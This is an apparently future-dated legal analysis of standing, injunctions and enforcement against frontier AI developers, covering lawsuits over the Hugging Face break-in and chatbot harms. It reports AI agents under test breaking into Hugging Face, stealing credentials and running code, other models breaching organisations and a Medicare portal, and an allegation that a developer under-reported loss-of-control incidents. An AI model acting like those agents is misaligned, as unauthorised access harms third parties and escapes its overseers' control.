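California's constitution has no equivalent of the "cases" and "controversies" limit, but individual statutes add their own requirements. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Anyone could sue under it on the public's behalf until 2004, when voters limited private suits to claimants who had lost money or property because of the challenged practice.

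An organisation can still meet that requirement without being a customer. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens an organisation's mission counts as a loss, as long as the work wasn't preparation for the lawsuit. But in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a group "cannot spend its way into standing" in federal court by gathering information and campaigning against what the defendant did. An AI safety group might therefore have standing in California state court but not in federal court, even with the same evidence.

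### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents took credentials and ran code on its servers for about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had reached only five customer datasets, all apparently linked to cybersecurity tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

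Hugging Face could easily show an injury. California's computer crime law lets the owner of a computer sue over damage from unauthorised access, and a federal statute gives a similar right. Neither claim requires a contract, though OpenAI had probably accepted the site's terms because it publishes open models there. But Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action, and in September it agreed to a takeover by Nvidia, which makes many of the chips OpenAI uses.

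On 29 September, a small non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco's state court over the Hugging Face hack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case as apparently the first public one of its kind. *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (California Political Review, 2026) reports that LASST does not claim to have been hacked itself. It therefore can't sue directly under the computer crime law. Instead, it relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. LASST is asking for an order against unauthorised access rather than damages.

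LASST claims it was injured because its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This closely follows *Aetna*, where the medical association had diverted 200 to 250 hours. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". It could argue that explaining the dangers of AI is LASST's normal work, so the break-in did not divert its staff. LASST must also prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. A California statute in force since January 2026 stops a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not establish what the developer knew.

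California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue without having been injured himself. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in the same court, alleging that it had misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, a harm to the community as a whole. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June, citing a similar power to act "in the public interest" in the complaint the office published.

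An attorney general can also obtain information that LASST can't. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations.

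Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Those organisations would have much the same claims as Hugging Face, with or without a contract. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the computer crime law would cover other developers' incidents too. None of the three organisations appears to have sued. An organisation with modest losses may reasonably prefer a quiet settlement and help with repairs.

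Bot Mutiny also reports that in June an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government could sue over access to its systems, including in the United States. British Columbia has already sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco over a school shooting. A Medicare patient would find it harder to sue. She has no contract with OpenAI that covers her Medicare records, and in an American federal court she would probably have to show that the agent or someone else had seen them. Australia's privacy tort doesn't require proof of loss, but it requires intentional or reckless conduct. Neither the government nor any patient is known to have sued.

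### One broken contract, six possible claimants

In the earlier example, a developer released a model before its testing firm had finished, and a patient died after an intruder used the model against a hospital. We assume that California law governs the contract, which doesn't mention outsiders.

| Claimant | Can it enforce the testing contract? | Best claim | Standing in federal court? |
|---|---|---|---|
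| Testing firm that lost its fee | Yes | Breach of contract | Yes |
| Business customer that had to replace the model | Probably not | Its own contract, or deception if the developer advertised the tests | Yes |
| Family of the patient, who never used the model | Probably not | Negligence | Yes |
| Employee fired for reporting the skipped tests | Probably not | Retaliation | Yes |
| Advocacy group that diverted staff time | No | Unfair competition | Probably not, but a California court might hear it |
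| State attorney general | No | Consumer protection, public nuisance or Senate Bill 53 | Not needed in state court |

The customer's claim is subject to whatever liability cap it accepted.

Fewer of the plaintiffs in the table could sue on the day before the release. The family and the customer would have no injury yet, and the employee could complain only if the company had already punished her. The testing firm and the attorney general would have the best chance of getting an order in time. But the firm has reasons to stay on good terms with the developer, and the attorney general may not know that anyone has skipped a test.

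### Contracts that let more people sue

The simplest improvement is to name the beneficiaries. The contract could state that the testing clause exists partly to protect the public and that three named non-profits may enforce it. That wording would meet all three parts of the California test much more clearly than an argument about unstated purposes. The contract should also bar the developer and the testing firm from changing the clause without the non-profits' consent, since otherwise those two parties could cancel it the day before a release.

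The non-profits would still need a way to learn of a breach, so the contract could entitle each of them to a copy of the test report before release. That would also help them establish standing in federal court, because a developer that skipped the tests would have deprived them of something specific. The parties could avoid most of the standing problem by agreeing to bring disputes in state court. Naming the whole public as a beneficiary would be less realistic, because no developer would accept unlimited claims from strangers.

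The developer could also make the promise separately to many people. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, a forum post, suggests this as a way to pay AI systems for behaving safely. An AI system can't sign a contract, so the developer would sign separate contracts with people the system trusts. Each person would provide consideration by publicly recommending that the system work for the developer. If the system behaved safely, the developer would pay those people, who would have promised to spend the money as the system wished. That last promise isn't legally enforceable.

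A developer could use the same structure for a testing promise by signing separate contracts with twenty researchers in several countries, each of whom agrees to review its safety reports in return. All twenty would be parties, so none would have to prove that she was an intended beneficiary. The promise would also be much harder to waive quietly. If each researcher had an independent 70% chance of agreeing to a waiver, the chance that all twenty agreed would be less than one in a thousand.

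The same arithmetic would block sensible changes, so the contracts should probably let a large majority approve an amendment. The researchers would also have lost little or no money if the developer broke its promise, so the contracts would have to give each of them the right to ask a court to order the developer to keep it. Even then, they might not sue. One comment under the forum post suggests that most of the scheme's credibility would come from the character of the people involved, not from the legal mechanism.

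### Statutes that let more people sue

Legislation can help people who have no contract. EU Directive 2020/1828 requires member states to let approved bodies, such as consumer associations, sue businesses that break certain EU laws in ways that harm consumers' interests. These laws include the AI Act and the rules against unfair commercial practices. To have a court stop a practice, a body doesn't have to show that any consumer has lost money or that the business was at fault. It could therefore challenge a false claim about safety tests before anyone was hurt. But the directive protects people as consumers and enforces EU law, so it would not give the injured hospital a claim or make a private testing contract enforceable.

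American legislatures could add a private right of action. California, for example, could amend Senate Bill 53, which only its attorney general can enforce, to use the enforcement model of Proposition 65, the state's law on toxic chemicals. Proposition 65 lets anyone sue a business for failing to warn people about an exposure. The claimant must first give officials 60 days' notice, and can keep a quarter of any penalty. Sixty days would be far too long for a dispute over the imminent release of an AI model, but a few days might be enough for the attorney general to decide whether to take the case.

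Even with a private right of action, a plaintiff in federal court must still show an injury. The False Claims Act avoids this problem by letting private persons sue on the government's behalf when someone has defrauded it. They can rely on the government's injury, and they typically keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. If a developer got paid by falsely telling the Defense Department that it had completed a required safety test, an employee who knew the truth might already be able to sue under the Act.

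### The objection about opportunistic suits

Critics of wide standing usually object that people will sue for money or leverage, and they can point to plenty of evidence from California. Before the state's Unfair Competition Law was reformed in 2004, one law firm used it to sue well over a thousand small businesses, many of them car repair shops, over minor violations and then demanded settlements. Critics make a similar complaint about some Proposition 65 suits.

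A frontier developer could be an even more attractive target because delays are expensive. If a one-week delay would cost it $100 million and a weak lawsuit had a 2% chance of causing one, the developer would rationally pay up to $2 million, plus the legal fees it would save, to settle. A competitor could fund the claim to slow the developer down or to get at its confidential documents. Developers might also respond to the risk of such suits by making fewer promises.

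Supporters of wider standing can reply that a legislature or a contract can limit who sues and what they gain. The EU directive, for example, makes the losing side pay the winner's costs, lets courts dismiss plainly unfounded cases early, and restricts funding by the defendant's competitors. A testing contract could let named non-profits seek a court order but not damages, and forbid them to accept money to drop a case. Frontier developers can also afford lawyers, unlike a car repair shop that settles for a few thousand dollars because fighting the suit would cost more.

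Narrow standing also has drawbacks. If only the direct victim could sue over the break-in at Hugging Face, no private claim would have reached a court. A short list of approved claimants therefore seems better than letting anyone sue, or letting only the victim and the attorney general sue. In a private contract, though, the developer would have a say in who is on the list, and would have good reason to prefer organisations that rarely go to court.

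## What can a civil court order, and how fast?

When someone with standing sues a developer, a civil court can award money, order the developer to do or stop doing something, and punish it for disobeying. In the leading American suits over injuries and copyright, claimants have so far won money through settlements. No judge in those suits appears to have ordered a developer to change or withdraw a model.

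### The lawsuits so far

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate celebrities and fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after becoming attached to one of the chatbots. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it was one of the first on whether an AI system can be a "product".

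No jury heard the case. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others. The parties did not disclose the settlement terms. Google was involved because of a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*.

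Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and blamed his "misuse" of it, pointing out that its terms prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm. In *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Thubron attributes several product changes to the suit, including a ban on discussing suicide with users under 18. OpenAI relaxed some related restrictions a month later.

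By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some claimants never used ChatGPT. The estate of Suzanne Adams sued because her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI tried to have the federal case dismissed as a duplicate, but the judge let both cases continue. In another case, a man claims that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him (Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*).

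The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, are seeking damages as well as limits on children's access to ChatGPT until its safety has been independently verified, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If a court granted those limits, it would impose a testing condition that no contract required.

The largest payment came from a copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He then let the authors represent a class covering nearly half a million works. If a jury had found the infringement wilful, it could have awarded up to $150,000 a work, or about $72 billion in total. Investors valued Anthropic at $183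 billion at the time. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a work, and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models.

The table separates changes a court required from those a company made while a suit was pending. A dash means no such change has been reported.

| Case | Filed | Main ruling | Result so far | Change a court required | Change during the suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
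| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | May 2025: most claims can proceed | Settled in January 2026 | – | No open-ended chat for under-18s |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | None on liability | No reported judgment | – | Parental controls; limits on discussing suicide with minors |
| Adams and Soelberg estates v. OpenAI | December 2025 | April 2026: federal case can proceed beside the state one | No reported judgment | – | – |
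| Tumbler Ridge shooting victims v. OpenAI | April and September 2026 | None on liability | OpenAI wants the first seven cases heard in Canada | – | – |
| *Habib v. OpenAI* | October 2026 | None | Pending | – | – |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | August 2024 | June 2025: training lawful, pirated library not | $1.5 billion settlement | Destroy pirated files, under a settlement that needed the judge's approval | – |

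### Stopping a release before trial

To halt a release, a claimant would ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court can decide the whole case. Federal judges use the test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The claimant must show that:

1. she is likely to win the case;
2. she is likely to suffer irreparable harm, which money could not repair, without the order;
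3. the balance of hardships favours her;
4. the order would serve the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's sonar training off California because sonar can injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the limits the Navy challenged. It held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm isn't enough for a preliminary injunction, and that the Navy's need for realistic training clearly outweighed the groups' interest in the whales. A developer with military customers would no doubt cite the case.

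An outside testing firm with a clear contract should be able to show it is likely to win. Irreparable harm is harder to show, because the harm has to be the firm's own. The danger to the public counts under the fourth part of the test, but the firm may lose only a fee. It could argue that it is losing its one chance to examine the model before release, and that money can't make up for that loss. The parties should write this into the contract. Many judges treat such a clause as useful evidence, though it doesn't bind them.

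The rules are somewhat easier for claimants in California. Federal courts there can accept "serious questions" about who will win if the balance of hardships tips sharply towards the claimant. State courts weigh the claimant's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. If a public body is enforcing a law that specifically allows injunctions, and will probably win, state courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. That presumption could help California's attorney general in his suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, but not the small non-profit suing over the same incident.

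In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so. The judge can do this without hearing the other side if the claimant shows that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. An order issued that way lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period. If a testing firm learned on Monday that an untested model was due for release on Friday, it could have an order by Thursday and keep it for up to four weeks, which might be long enough to finish the tests.

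However, the firm may have to post a bond. Federal rules require private claimants to provide security for the losses the defendant would suffer if the order turned out to be wrong. If a week's delay costs a developer $100 million, a four-week order could justify a $400 million bond, and even a 1% fee to a bonding company would be $4 million. Judges can set a much lower bond, and sometimes require almost nothing from public-interest groups. The contract could also fix a modest bond in advance, which the judge would probably respect.

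A developer might also argue that an order against publishing a model restricts its speech. American courts are very reluctant to stop speech before it happens, and it is unsettled whether a model or its output counts as speech. A contract would help against this argument. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect two newspapers from a claim for breaking a promise to keep a source's name secret. That case was about damages, so it doesn't guarantee an injunction.

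If the claimant wins at trial, the court can make an injunction permanent. A Munich court issued a similar order against OpenAI in November 2025, a year after the music licensing society GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics in its models and reproducing them without a licence, though the ruling was open to appeal. German courts normally grant an injunction once they find copyright infringement, whereas American judges must first weigh much the same factors as in *Winter*. That difference would matter less in a contract case, because German law usually entitles a party to performance of a promise.

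### Making the developer obey

A party that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court. The judge can fine it for every day it refuses to comply, make it compensate the other side and, in serious cases, refer it for prosecution. A large enough daily fine would make disobedience unprofitable even for a frontier developer. But judges generally won't find a party in contempt if there was fair ground to doubt that the order prohibited its conduct, so the order needs precise wording.

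Apple's dispute with Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, shows how a company can obey the words of an order while defeating its purpose. In 2021 a federal judge ordered Apple to let app developers link to other ways of paying. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them, restricted where they could appear, and added a warning screen that the court found Apple had designed to put users off. In April 2025, more than three years after the original order, the judge held Apple in contempt. An appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that doesn't mention the company's conduct.

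An AI developer would have even more room for this kind of evasion. If a judge prohibited the release of one named model, the developer could train it for another week, rename it and release it. It could also give the model to "trial partners" and deny that this was a release. A better order would cover any model derived from the original and define release as giving access to anyone outside the company. If the Supreme Court rules for Apple, claimants will have to anticipate every such trick.

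The order also has to reach everyone who can keep the system running. A federal injunction binds the defendant, its employees and agents, and others who knowingly help it disobey, but it doesn't automatically bind an independent cloud provider or a customer with its own copy of the model. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an AI agent: the model, the agent's connections to other tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If a judge orders a developer to switch off its model, instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect.

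It is very hard to prove that a developer has deleted a model. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models they built with improperly collected data. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to destroy face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. But the agency relied on the company's sworn statement that it had destroyed them. Anyone with access can copy a model's weights quickly, and further training can make the copy hard to recognise. Perez suggests that an agency could learn to check such claims through long-term supervision, but that a court issuing a single order may lack the access and expertise to do so.

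Courts can appoint a special master, an outsider who supervises compliance and reports to the judge. The settlement that ended the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code. A similar committee could inspect a developer's servers, logs and backups, but it would struggle to find a copy that an employee had taken home.

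### How long a dispute can last

*hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows the risk of relying on temporary orders. LinkedIn tried to stop hiQ, a data analytics company, from collecting information on LinkedIn users' public profiles. In 2017 hiQ obtained a preliminary injunction that made LinkedIn stop blocking it, and an appeals court upheld the order twice. Perez recounts that in November 2022, more than five years after the dispute began, the trial court upheld LinkedIn's contractual ban on this kind of collection. The parties then agreed to a permanent injunction against hiQ, and hiQ had to destroy the data and its source code.

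hiQ therefore got its first order quickly and lost years later. In a case about an AI release, the preliminary ruling would probably decide the dispute in practice. A model released in the first month would be obsolete by the fifth year. If a judge wrongly blocked it, winning at the end would be little comfort to the developer, apart from whatever it could recover from the bond.

Disputes over where a case should be heard also take time. In April 2026, the families of seven people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI in the United States because it had not warned the police about the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT. Thirty more people who were at the school sued in September. The same day, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the first seven cases, arguing that a court in British Columbia would be more suitable, according to NPR's *New lawsuits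 claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

### How often courts stop harmful AI systems

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, has tried to measure who stops AI systems when something goes wrong. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which contained 1,480 incidents. He used 80 of them to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

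In 972 of those incidents, about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system. The remaining 241 break down as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or official | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

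Only 13 of the 41 court orders rested on private law, such as contract or tort. Those 13 make up about 1% of all the incidents. In one, an Italian court held in 2020 that Deliveroo's system for ranking its food delivery riders was discriminatory and had to change. The other 28 orders relied on public law, including constitutional and human rights law.

The study also considered whether someone could have stopped the system, and found no case where this was impossible. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had the means and did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. For the most autonomous systems, however, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 such cases. A contract that gives someone a right to stop an AI agent may therefore be useless unless it also requires the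 developer to build a way to do it.

These figures have serious limits. The database contains only publicly reported incidents, so a danger that someone quietly averted is less likely to appear. The study also didn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete, which makes courts look less effective because they usually act afterwards. In 2016, for example, a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one hitting a small child, and that didn't count.

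The classification was also uncertain. The two models' labels for what had stopped the system matched in 80% of incidents, but their labels for whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60%. Perez settled the disagreements using rules he had set after seeing a preview of 200 incidents. He then checked 24 of the harder cases where the labels matched, and changed five. He had no measure of agreement for whether the missing element was legal or technical. His result on that question depends heavily on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen for them.

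The low number of private-law orders may also understate the influence of private law. The most common kind of stop was a private decision, and some companies may have made that decision because they feared a lawsuit. The published counts don't show how many.

Perez also looked for rules on stopping AI in forty laws, standards and corporate policies. Only seven contained a binding requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Three of these cover stopping an AI system while it is running, and of those only the EU act covers the general-purpose models that frontier developers build. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Senate Bill 53, New York's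 RAISE Act and the White House Accord do not give anyone the power to halt a model. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI discuss delaying development or release, but do not commit the companies to stopping a model that is already in use.

The survey isn't exhaustive. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, so binding rules look rarer than they would if those laws were grouped together. The survey also leaves out general enforcement powers, such as a court's ordinary power to issue an injunction, so a country with no AI-specific rule in the survey could still have judges who could stop a system.

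### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could act far faster than most courts. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with added filters that diverted risky requests to a weaker model. Only selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

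The government's stated concern was a method of bypassing the filters. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a new filter against the method, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The legal basis for the order is unclear. The government called it an export-control directive and cited national security authorities, but did not publish the document or say which specific power it was using. President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI only a week earlier, but Perez concludes that it supplied no basis for the directive. The executive order expressly avoided requiring government approval before release.

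A court would have been slower but more transparent. When Anthropic challenged the Defense Department's supply chain designation that spring, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction 23 days after the date on the designation. That is very fast for a complicated case, but longer than the whole June withdrawal lasted. Anthropic also got a public hearing, written reasons and a chance to appeal. The June order came with no published evidence and no set procedure for lifting it.

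Courts can also block a government order to stop an activity. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the suspension because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this wasn't contempt, because the injunction covered only the original order. A developer that wins a similar case may therefore face a new directive the next day.

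### Secrecy and technical knowledge

A public trial can inform legislators, investors and potential victims, but few cases get that far. The Character.AI settlements produced no findings about what the company knew or how its safety measures worked. Arbitration clauses keep other disputes out of court. Even in open court, judges often let companies file trade secrets under seal, and a developer would probably claim that its test results, training methods and security weaknesses qualify. Some secrecy protects claimants, as with the sealing of Adam Raine's chat logs, or the public, as when a court withholds instructions for getting around a model's safeguards.

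Most judges have no technical training. Alsup, who handled *Bartz*, was unusual in having learned some Java for an earlier software case. A judge asked for an emergency order might have two days to decide whether a safety test was reliable, with a confident expert on each side. She could appoint her own expert, but finding someone with no ties to the developer, its competitors or the testing firm would take time. She would not have to assess the test's reliability if the contract prohibited release until a named firm had delivered its report.

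Negligence cases raise harder technical questions because a claimant generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable. A developer could argue that nobody could have predicted the chain of events through which its AI agent caused the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that courts should be sceptical of this defence because developers choose to build systems that are hard to predict. It proposes relaxing the foreseeability requirement when a court decides whether the developer owed a duty of care, while still examining in detail whether the developer was careless and whether that caused the injury. Developers might reply that nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable system that is easy to predict. That seems fair, but it is also a reason to do more testing before release.

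### When the damages exceed what a developer can pay

Liability can deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, listing assets of $50 million to $100 million and liabilities in the same range, according to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale* (2026). Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of its technology, and Character.AI planned to close its platform if nobody bought it, according to Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Character.AI's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company had also lost its core team to Google,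 so lawsuits were probably only part of the reason for the bankruptcy.

Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company. People with unsettled injury claims usually have to share what is left with the company's other unsecured creditors. State officials can generally continue a suit to stop harmful conduct, but they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy. If Character.AI went bankrupt, a family that had also sued Google would have a much better chance of full payment.

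Frontier developers have far more money, but the worst harms could still cost more than they have. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. That is roughly eight times what Anthropic was worth when it listed. Its shares would also collapse if its model had helped cause a pandemic, so the victims would recover much less than the company had been worth before. A severe enough catastrophe might also leave no working courts.

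Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial solution in 2024. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, he would let juries add punitive damages for the risk the developer took, so that the developer pays for that risk while it still has the money. If an accident caused $1 million in harm but had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, the extra award would be $100 million.

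Current law mostly rules this out. Ordinary carelessness doesn't meet California's standard for punitive damages, and the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. That would limit the award in this example to less than $10 million. A legislature could change California's standard but not the Supreme Court's limit, which comes from the Constitution. Estimating the one in 10,000 chance would also be extremely difficult.

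### Changes before any judgment

Lawsuits can also affect developers without a court order or award. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats with minors took effect before the settlement, and affected its product more than the $100 recoveries available under many chatbot terms could. Sometimes a company acts before anyone sues. In 2025, Character.AI removed chatbots based on characters such as Elsa and Darth Vader after Disney sent a letter demanding that it stop infringing Disney's copyrights. Anthropic had started buying and scanning printed books before the *Bartz* plaintiffs sued, partly because it had become wary of using pirated ones, according to Alsup's ruling. But it kept the pirated copies, which cost it $1.5 billion.

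Lawsuits can also lead to legislation. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Character.AI cases prompted California's legislators to pass new rules for chatbots. Perez counts thirteen such statutes in twelve states. All require chatbots to disclose that they are machines and to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires companies to end a dangerous conversation.

It is difficult to tell how much of this the lawsuits caused, because regulators, journalists and parents were pressing the companies at the same time. Voluntary changes are also easy to reverse, as OpenAI's relaxation of its mental health restrictions suggests. If a court had ordered those restrictions, OpenAI would have had to ask a judge before relaxing them.

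Litigation can also force companies to disclose information outsiders could not otherwise get. Each side can demand relevant documents and question the other's employees under oath. In the New York copyright cases, judges made OpenAI give the claimants' lawyers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. A founder's private notes became public in *Musk v. OpenAI*. An executive who expects lawyers to read her messages has a reason to take a safety warning seriously, or at least to record why she rejected it.

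The Tumbler Ridge cases may test this. OpenAI's systems flagged the suspect's account eight months before the shooting, and the company closed it, but she opened another. The claimants allege that safety staff recommended telling the police and that public relations officials overruled them. OpenAI denies this and says public relations played no part in the decision. If the cases continue, internal records could show who is right, although the claimants' lawyers might see them long before the public does.

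The same cases also illustrate Ramakrishnan's point that liability can discourage developers from looking for risks. The claim against OpenAI is strong partly because the company was monitoring conversations and noticed the danger. A company that never monitored them would have faced a weaker claim, unless the court decided that it should have been monitoring. The chatbot companies changed their products only after teenagers had died and their parents had sued, whereas a contractual duty to monitor or test could apply before the first injury. If a model's first serious accident is a pandemic, developers will have no earlier lawsuits to learn from.

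## What changes when there are only a few developers?

The same few companies will be parties to almost every contract about frontier AI safety and defendants in almost every lawsuit. This makes each of them harder to bargain with and to beat in court. But a contract needs very few signatures to cover nearly the whole industry.

### How concentrated is the industry?

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Under American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if the squares of all the companies' percentage shares add up to more than 1,800. The squares for these three companies alone add up to 2,770. OpenAI's share had been about 50% two years earlier, so a leader can lose its lead quickly, but OpenAI lost customers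 mostly to Anthropic and Google rather than to newcomers.

The cloud and chip markets that developers rely on are at least as concentrated. In July 2025, Britain's competition authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes near-monopolies further down the supply chain, held by TSMC in advanced chips and ASML in the machines that print them. He also cites a RAND study that found signs of a natural monopoly in foundation models, meaning a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model is a very large one-time expense, and each extra customer adds comparatively little to it.

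Ownership links companies at different layers of the AI industry. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Amazon also rents computers to Anthropic and sells its own AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A newcomer would struggle to raise that much, and a company that has promised to pay it would have great difficulty keeping up the payments during a long delay.

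### Customers, evaluators and insurers

A customer can negotiate only if it can credibly threaten to leave. With three main suppliers offering similar standard terms, it has few alternatives. Leaving is also expensive, because a business that has built its software and staff training around one model has to redo much of that work. Mayer Brown's *Key contract issues in agentic AI implementation and integration deals* (2026) lists dependence on one vendor and exit planning among the critical issues in contracts for AI agents. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo, only 11% of businesses had switched suppliers in the past year, though some of the others presumably stayed because they were satisfied.

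Many large customers use several models, which makes it easier for them to leave a developer. That gives them leverage over price, but less over safety. A developer can give one customer a discount, but delaying a release for testing delays it for everyone. If a customer who pays $2 million a year asks for a delay that would cost the developer $100 million, the developer would rather lose the customer. About fifty customers of that size would have to threaten to leave together to match that cost.

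When there are only a few developers, evaluators also depend heavily on each one for income. International ethics rules for accountants require safeguards when a listed company supplies more than 15% of its auditor's fees for two years running, and the auditor generally has to resign if that continues for five years. An evaluation firm whose only clients were the five frontier developers, all paying equal fees, would get 20% of its income from each, which is above that threshold.

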